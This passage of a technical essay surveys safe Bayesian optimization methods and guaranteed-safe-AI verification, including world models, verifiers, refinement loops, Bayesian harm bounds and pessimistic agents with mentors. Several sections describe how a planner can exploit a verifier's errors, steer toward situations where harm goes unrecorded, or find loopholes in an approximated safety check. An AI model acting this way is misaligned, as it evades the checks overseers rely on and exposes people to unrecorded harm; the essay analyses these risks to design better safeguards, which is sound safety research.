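Unsafe regions make this harder, because the norm depends on the function at every input, including those the learner must never try. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by $a$ at every step. With $a=0.9999$, a deviation of 1 shrinks to less than 0.0001 after 100,000 steps. With $a=1.0001$, it grows to about 22,000. A score based on that deviation would drop sharply over a tiny change in $a$, so its norm would be enormous even if the score were smooth over all the inputs the learner needs to try.

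Choosing a very large $B$ as a precaution doesn't work either. One test with an assumed noise variance of 0.01 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the tested input. The lower bound is then at least 1 below the best guess if $B$ is 10, and at least 2 below if $B$ is 20. If the starting score exceeds the threshold by less than that, the learner can't yet add any new inputs to the safe set. This is why more than two thirds of the runs with $B=20$ never got started. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a limit five times the true norm left no input the algorithm could consider safe.

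### Does a violation repair the set?

A violation at least proves that something is wrong. Suppose SafeOpt added $x'$ to the safe set because of its lower bound at $x$, and the true score at $x'$ is below $h$. If the Lipschitz constant is correct, then

$$f(x)\le f(x')+L|x-x'|<h+L|x-x'|\le\ell(x),$$

so the lower bound at $x$ was above the true score. Unlike the locked gate, this excluded error does produce evidence, but the evidence is the accident itself.

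The measurement then corrects the estimate nearby. The kernel's length scale, the distance over which it closely correlates values, determines how far the correction extends. With the common bell-shaped kernel, one exact measurement reduces the standard deviation by about a fifth at a distance of one length scale, and by less than 1% at two. In the version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues describe, an input never leaves the safe set, even after a violation, but sampling it again serves no purpose once the upper bound there is below the threshold.

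The error remains beyond that neighbourhood. A fixed $\beta$ is still too small by the same amount, and if the designer uses the formula, new data change only the noise term, not $B$. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) shows a run in which the true norm is 2 and SafeOpt assumes 0.4. The algorithm cannot correct this assumption and makes unsafe trials. A designer could stop the run after the first violation and raise $\beta$ by hand, but hard safety requirements don't allow violations as part of tuning.

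An error that overstates danger produces even less evidence. The learner stays out of the region, so it gets no violation or disappointing score to suggest that it could have entered safely.

### What can replace the norm?

Three remedies avoid the need to guess the norm, and each requires something else in its place.

| Remedy | What it relies on | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | Correct limits on the function's slope and on the noise | No violations |
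| Norm estimation (2025 version) | Random functions that resemble the true one | No violations, with a chosen probability |
| Online conformal calibration | A starting set that stays safe, and feedback after every trial | Violations in at most a chosen share of trials |

**LoSBO.** Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which stops using the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If a trial at $x$ gives a measured score $y$ and the noise is never larger than $E$, the true score at $x$ is at least $y-E$. An input $x'$ is therefore safe if

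$$y-E-L|x-x'|\ge h.$$

From a measured score of 5.2 with noise of at most 0.2, the learner can again classify the robot's settings from 0.7 to 1.3 as safe. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe input to try next, but if the model is wrong, the learner only wastes trials. The designer can set $\beta$ to any value without affecting safety.

On the 100 test functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. The researchers gave LoSBO a correct slope limit by computing it from each test function and raising it by 10%. The results therefore show how well the method works when its assumption holds, but they don't measure how often an engineer could supply a correct limit. If the robot's score can change by 20 per unit instead of 10, the true score at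 1.3 could be as low as −1. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that in some cases it doesn't.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue that a slope limit, unlike the norm, can sometimes be derived from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object in the 2025 paper that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating the norm. Both points seem right, and their relative importance depends on the machine. A motor with known torque limits may well have a usable slope limit, but the system that becomes unstable at $a=1$ hardly has one, because its score drops abruptly at that point. Estimating the slope from trials doesn't solve the problem, since those trials would already have to be safe.

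PACSBO, the method in the 2024 paper, estimates the norm by generating many random functions that fit the data so far, computing their norms, and using the average plus a margin as $B$. In an example with a true norm of 1, this gave a limit of 5.71 after five samples, 2.96 after twenty and 1.71 after fifty. The method assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues note that this can fail if the true norm is very large and there are few samples. PACSBO tuned a real pendulum without a failure, but the paper does not prove that the complete algorithm is safe.

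The 2025 version estimates the norm of the true function by taking the norms of 1,000 random functions, discarding roughly the 80 largest, and using the largest that remains. Its safety proof assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 89%. In a check on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two.

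Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small regions around the inputs already tried, so that a steep change elsewhere doesn't widen the bounds near the data. The method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six simulated control tasks. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when given a low guess for the norm, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander, and mostly explored little or stopped early when given a high one. The new method also tuned a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

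The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is a prior belief about the function. The designer now chooses a way of generating random functions instead of guessing a number, but a function with a sharp drop is still an excluded error if this procedure almost never produces it. The estimate is also not designed to recover from such an error. In the safety proof, the method keeps the smaller of its old and new estimates, so data that revealed a larger norm would not raise $B$.

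*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the smoothness of the function. Its method adjusts $\beta$ with a counter that rises after each violation and falls after each safe trial. When the counter reaches 1, $\beta$ becomes infinite and the learner may use only its starting set. Below 1, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations that covers a share of the bell curve equal to the counter, so a counter of 0.9 gives a $\beta$ of about 1.6.

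Suppose the designer tolerates violations in 30% of 50 trials, uses the same step size as in the paper's simulations, and starts the counter at 0. Each violation adds about 1.45, and each safe trial subtracts about 0.55. If the first trial is a violation, the counter rises above 1 and the learner must return to its starting set. After three safe trials in a row, the counter is below 0, $\beta$ is 0, and the learner relies on its best guess with no margin. If the run begins with safe trials instead, they lower the counter, so it takes more than one violation to send the learner back. These adjustments keep the total at 15 violations or fewer for any function. If the safety feedback is noisy, the method counts a trial as a violation unless the measurement clears an extra margin, and the limit then holds with a chosen probability.

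In a simulation with the wrong kernel, this method stayed within the 30% limit and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by the twentieth trial. SafeOpt exceeded the limit for a large part of the run and levelled off at 94.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested film recommendations, counting a rating below 4 out of 5 as a violation. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm of 3, missed its target of no violations, while the new method met every target rate they set. In a simulated chemical reactor, the new method met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large enough to widen its bounds.

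Here a violation can change the bounds everywhere, but only for a few trials. The guarantee counts every violation equally, which is better suited to film ratings than to certifying an AI system whose worst plan could cause a disaster. It also assumes that the learner can always return to its starting set, which a robot can't do if the first violation puts it in a river.

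## How should a safety world model be refined when a planner exploits it?

SafeOpt checks single settings against a bound on one measured score. A verifier for a more capable AI system has to check whole plans, usually before anyone has tried them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build guaranteed safe AI, the approach based on such checks, from three components:

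- The safety world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example a chance of injury of at most 1% per trip.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof is about the model, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification. They mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Even a correct proof about the software may not protect against such attacks if the model leaves those properties out.

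The same researchers propose monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the model is wrong. Adding a step that repairs the model turns this into a refinement loop.

1. The planner looks for the plan with the highest reward among those the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts a plan if its harm stays within the limit in every model of the confidence set.
2. The system carries out the plan, in real use or in a test, and a monitor compares the results with the predictions.
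3. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over and engineers correct the models.
4. The planner searches again with the corrected models.

The backup is necessary because switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous. It also needs separate testing, because if engineers have verified it only against the same world model, the error that affected the main controller may also affect the backup.

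### Where the work stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme in this area, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs.

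The plan has changed a lot since then. The new programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for formal modelling and verification. It also put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, although existing projects continue. The programme ends in late 2027.

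Engineers can write down much of a world model for software, such as which inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. A model of roads, people or power grids relies more on learning from data, and a refinement loop would have the most to correct there. ARIA's first large demonstrations will be about software, though it still hopes to extend its tools to these other systems.

### Four routes and a 1% limit

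Suppose a delivery company lets an AI planner choose among four routes, with a limit of 1% on the chance of harm per trip.

| Route | Reward | True chance of harm | Chance of harm in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Below 1% in all of them |
| B | 9 | 10% | Below 1% in all of them |
| C | 4 | 10% | Below 1% in all of them |
| D | 20 | 0 | Above 1% in at least one |

The verifier accepts A, B and C, and the planner takes B because it pays most. The first accident comes on the tenth trip on average, though about 4% of the time the company gets through 30 trips without one. One accident in ten trips isn't strong evidence that the models are wrong, because even if the risk were exactly 1%, about a tenth of ten-trip runs would have at least one accident. A cautious company would withdraw the route anyway, investigate and correct the models.

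The planner then switches to A. The loop has corrected the error about B, and every later prediction comes true. But the models are still as wrong about C as they were about B. This is a dormant error, one in a region that the current planner has no reason to enter. If roadworks close A, or a customer raises the payment for C to 6, the planner will take C and the verifier will accept it, even though the chance of harm will be ten times the limit. The company can't foresee this from its long safe record, because all the recent trips were on A.

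Correcting B may also correct C, depending on what the engineers change. If they only raise the estimate for B, the estimate for C stays wrong. If they discover that both routes cross a kind of bridge that freezes early, and correct how the models treat such bridges, they fix both errors. So it is worth looking for the cause of an accident even after the planner has stopped using the route.

Using route A instead of D costs the company 15 per trip, and the loop never reveals this loss. An optimistic learner would try D if any model in its set predicted a good enough result. The verifier accepts D only if every model predicts that it is safe, so one model that wrongly predicts otherwise is enough to keep D out of use.

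The loop makes the models accurate where this planner goes, provided that the harm there gets recorded.

### Harm that no sensor records

Suppose one trip in ten on B leaks a chemical into the groundwater, and the company has no sensor for it. The planner can use B for years without triggering a correction. A model in which B is harmless predicts the same records as one in which B leaks undetected, so no number of trips can show which model is right.

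Visits can even make the models worse. A model with the right leak rate, but built on the wrong assumption that the sensors would detect a leak, gives 50 trips with no recorded leak a probability of only 0.5%. A learner that treats the records as accurate would replace this model with one in which B is harmless.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with two theories. In the first, the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and in the second, it means that the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities don't change. Once it fails, the data come from the second theory, and the first tends to lose credibility. An agent could also exploit such failures by steering towards situations in which harm goes unrecorded.

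Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration and treating interference with the records as a harm in its own right. The system could then try to avoid the first instance of tampering. This doesn't help with groundwater that nobody measured. For such side effects, the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, an abstract for a research project, proposes that AI systems track as many variables as possible. Someone still has to install the sensors, and their choice of what to measure determines which harms the loop can find.

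### Can the model carry its own uncertainty?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Their first reply is that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier then takes into account. They give a simple example. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

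$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $n=1000$, this is only 37%. To guarantee 99% over the same thousand steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in 100,000.

The formula also requires the limit on $\varepsilon$ to hold at every step, conditional on the model having been right so far. If it holds only for each step on its own, the errors could all fall in different runs, and the guarantee drops to $1-n\varepsilon$, which is zero for the numbers above.

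A planner's search can also make a verifier's errors far more frequent than random testing suggests. Suppose the verifier accepts 100,000 plans and is wrong about 100 of them, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 for a plan chosen at random. An auditor who tests 500 random plans has a 61% chance of finding no error. Now suppose the 100 dangerous plans have the highest predicted rewards because they skip time-consuming precautions. A planner that picks the accepted plan with the highest predicted reward will always pick a dangerous one, so its error rate is 1, even though the auditor's estimate was fair for random plans.

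Even a less thorough search can do damage. If the planner picks at random from the top 1% of plans, the mismatch factor is 100, and up to 10% of its choices can be wrong. With that error rate at each step, the formula guarantees only 35% after ten steps.

The search does no harm if the verifier's probabilities are the correct Bayesian ones, given a prior that accurately describes how such worlds arise, and the planner has no information that the verifier lacks. In that case, the planner's choice adds no information about which plans are dangerous. The search can do harm when the prior excludes the truth or the planner has information that the verifier lacks.

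This also weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' reply that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. That may be true, but the verifier doesn't gain an accurate model just because the planner has one. A planner with a more accurate model than the verifier's is in the best position to find the verifier's errors.

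They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and is an advantage over a test whose assumptions are unwritten. But it requires a model in which the assumptions are written down. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits often remain outside current world models. Such a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, but a safety engineer also needs to know what happens if visibility gets worse during a trip, and whether the vehicle's safety case still applies.

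### Models that allow more than can happen

The framework has a stronger answer, which is to use a model that deliberately allows too much. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions over next states that the model permits after action $a$ in state $s$. The model is a sound over-approximation if the real distribution is always in this set. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{real chance of harm under }\pi\;\le\;\max\ \text{chance of harm under }\pi,$$

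where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing distributions from the sets. The inequality holds because the real world is one of those ways.

This guarantee covers every plan, so a planner can't break it by searching harder. The model doesn't have to be precise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring the verifier to check them all. For example, a car's world model would allow for a pedestrian either stepping into the road or staying out of it, without predicting which.

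A model that puts the harm on routes B and C between 0 and 15% is sound, and the verifier rejects both. If the model gives D the same range, the verifier rejects D too, and if the company widened the range for A as well, no route would pass. A sound over-approximation removes errors that overstate safety, but it can leave the system with very few permitted actions.

Soundness is a claim about the world, so the verifier can't prove it by checking plans against the model. If the range for B were 0 to 0.8%, the model would allow for uncertainty and still exclude the true value. Engineers may be able to establish soundness for a motor with known limits. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious version, proving that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. They would also require in the specification that the system stay within the conditions where those laws are known to be accurate,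 so that the planner doesn't look for good plans outside them. They expect the computation needed to build and verify such models to be a major obstacle.

### A pessimist with a mentor

When nobody can list the dangers in advance, a system can avoid doing anything unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent has a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, that can act on its behalf.

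1. The agent gives every world model in its class a prior probability and updates these by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability, for example 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest value in the least favourable of these models.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent does.

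The safety theorem concerns any event $E$, such as taking route B, that a program can recognise from the history and the action just chosen, within set limits on computation. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy in which all rewards are zero forever once $E$ has happened. Until $E$ happens, both make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the agent's set. Causing $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

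This is much the same construction as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the threat of endless punishment kept an agent on a bad policy. Here it keeps the agent away from actions without precedent. The agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the copy. (Cohen and Hutter write this probability as the weight of the true world times a constant that depends on $E$.) Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 1% and the copy a thousandth of that. For 99% confidence, $1-\beta$ can be at most one in ten million. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over. In this example that helps by a factor of 100 at most.

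If the mentor only takes A, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to take B, C or D. So D can stay unused here too, unless the mentor knows to take it. If the mentor regularly takes D, the agent has to learn from this, because Cohen and Hutter also proved that its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero over time.

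The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time. An observer could therefore tell the agent's behaviour from the mentor's, however high $\beta$ is.

Computing the agent's policy is intractable except for very simple model classes, and the performance results hold only in the limit. Safety also depends on the mentor, because the theorem doesn't rule out a catastrophe that the mentor causes. The proof also assumes that the true world is in the model class. Cohen and Hutter point out that this assumption would be harmless if the class contained all computable worlds, but no practical system can use such a class.

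*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also assumes that the imitator's model class contains the true demonstrator, but concedes that this is often infeasible because a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. It suggests that an imitator might still be safe if the best approximation in its class rarely causes bad events, but leaves this for further research. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian learner's prediction losses can be bounded even if its prior excludes the truth, though all existing proofs that it acts well assume the prior includes the truth.

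### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues propose a check that could run before each action an AI system takes, regardless of how the system chose the action. The check uses a set of theories about the world and calculates how much harm the most alarming plausible theory predicts. It ranks the theories by their current probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.

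Suppose the verifier has two theories about route B. The first has a probability of 95% and predicts harm of 0.1%, while the second has a probability of 5% and predicts harm of 10%. The average prediction is about 0.6%, so a verifier that uses the average would accept the route. With $\alpha=0.01$, the second theory counts as plausible, so the bound is 10% and the verifier refuses the route. With $\alpha=0.1$, the second theory is excluded and the verifier accepts the route.

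The theorem shows how small $\alpha$ has to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, however long the system runs. So if

$$\alpha<\delta\times\text{prior probability of the true theory},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always counts as plausible, and the real chance of harm never exceeds the bound. With a prior of 1% and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. The data don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own choices affect what it sees next.

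If every theory puts the harm on B below 1%, the prior probability of the truth is zero and no $\alpha$ is small enough. With independent data, the learner then settles on the best-fitting theories, as in Berk's result. These theories may fit all the trips on A perfectly and still be wrong about C.

The check was tested on a bandit problem with ten options, in which a reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible reward vectors, all equally likely at first, and each of the 10,000 runs lasted up to 25 steps. With a small $\alpha$, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. For $\delta=0.05$, the theorem would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005 here.

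Even with a large $\alpha$, the bound was usually at least as high as the true risk when the agent chose its options at random, but this was due to the safer options. For options with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. A planner that favors high rewards would often have picked options where the bound failed.

The experiment drew the true reward vector from the same set that the learner considered, so it didn't test what happens when the true vector is outside that set. Bengio and colleagues also list computing the bound as an open problem. A neural network would have to approximate it, and the agent might learn to find loopholes in the approximation.

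A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a lot of harm in total. If every action in a run of 25 had a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying during the run would be 93%. For the delivery company, a hundred trips at 1% each would give a 63% chance of at least one accident. A specification for long use has to limit the total risk as well as the risk per trip.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

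Both proposals require the class to contain a complete and correct theory of the world. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to relax this requirement. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which launched the approach in 2020, presents it as a way to handle a truth that lies outside the prior. A hypothesis can give a convex set of probability distributions for what happens next, rather than just one, and a learner judges its options by the worst distribution in the set.

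Kosoy (2017) had already used such sets for prediction in *Forecasting using incomplete models* and called the setting "partially realizable". In this setting, the world must obey some hypothesis in the class but may behave in any way that hypothesis allows, even in response to the forecast.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a program that predicts the label of each input without predicting the inputs themselves. The paper proves that one very general predictor learns to keep its predictions within any computable limits on the probability of the next observation.

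Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this from predictions to decisions. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of decision $a$ that the partial model $M$ allows. If $M$ is true, the regret after $T$ decisions is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\text{expected total reward},$$

in the worst world that $M$ allows. The learner has to do about as well as the best worst-case guarantee that $M$ provides. If several partial models are true at once, it has to match the most favourable of these guarantees.

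In the delivery robot example, the chance of digging free is really 1/10, but every model in the robot's class sets it to 1/2. A partial model could allow any chance from 1/20 to 1/2, varying from day to day. Suppose the chance of mud is known to be 1/4 and each decision covers a long stretch of driving. The shortcut then guarantees only 1/6 per step, compared with 1/2 for the road, which is also the better choice in reality. If a narrower model with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 were also true, the shortcut would guarantee about 0.62 per step, and the robot would have to learn to use it.

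Partial models are easier to get right than complete ones, but at least one of them still has to be true. If all of them put the harm on B below 1% when it is actually higher, the error remains. A very wide model, such as one that allows anything from 0 to 15% harm on D, contains the truth, but its worst case gives a verifier no reason to accept the route.

Appel and Kosoy's guarantee also concerns total reward, so the learner can still make serious mistakes while it explores. For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their regret bound grows as $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This improves on an earlier bound that grew as $T^{2/3}$, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. According to Ammann, ARIA's toolkit is meant to support this kind of uncertainty alongside ordinary probabilities, so the idea may be tested in practice.

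### Testing where the planner doesn't go

Since none of these methods removes the need for a good set of hypotheses, a developer also needs tests chosen independently of the planner's current preferences. In the four-route example, the first step is to test route B for accidents before customers use it. If the risk of an accident is 10% per trip, 29 trips on a closed track with a dummy load have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The track has to reproduce whatever causes the harm. A simulation built from the same world model wouldn't help, because it would contain the same error.

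Testing only the planner's highest-ranked plan would still miss C. The developer can change the rewards during testing to make each route in turn the most attractive, much as reward-free exploration does with invented rewards. Other planners and longer searches may expose further errors. Employing people to try to break the system also makes sense. ARIA's cybersecurity call has separate tracks for teams that build and verify components and for ARIA's red team, which attacks them.

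Route D needs a different kind of test because the verifier blocks it whatever the reward, so the developer has to suspend that block on the test track. If 299 trips on D there cause no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that its risk is below 1% per trip, provided the track is realistic and the trips are independent. The company could then gain 15 per trip by using D.

Some of the tests should come from a sample that doesn't depend on any planner, as in Ross and Bagnell's loop, because it can reveal errors that none of the chosen objectives would lead to. The developer should report the error rate on this sample separately from the rate on the planner's own plans. Sampling every combination of state and action is rarely possible. The simulated taxi has 3,000 combinations, and at 299 trips for each, the developer would need about 900,000 trips. The developer therefore has to rely heavily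 on knowledge of which errors share a cause.

A certificate based on such tests should state which planner, task and operating conditions it covers. Raising the reward for C from 4 to 6, lengthening the search or using a more capable planner should each trigger a new check before the planner can act. Dalrymple and colleagues propose certificates that last for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. An expiry date helps with gradual changes but may not catch a sudden one in time, such as a change in the reward for C the day after approval.

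A sound over-approximation needs fewer of these checks because it covers every planner and every reward, but it still needs a new check when the world changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change would be weak evidence about the risk after it.
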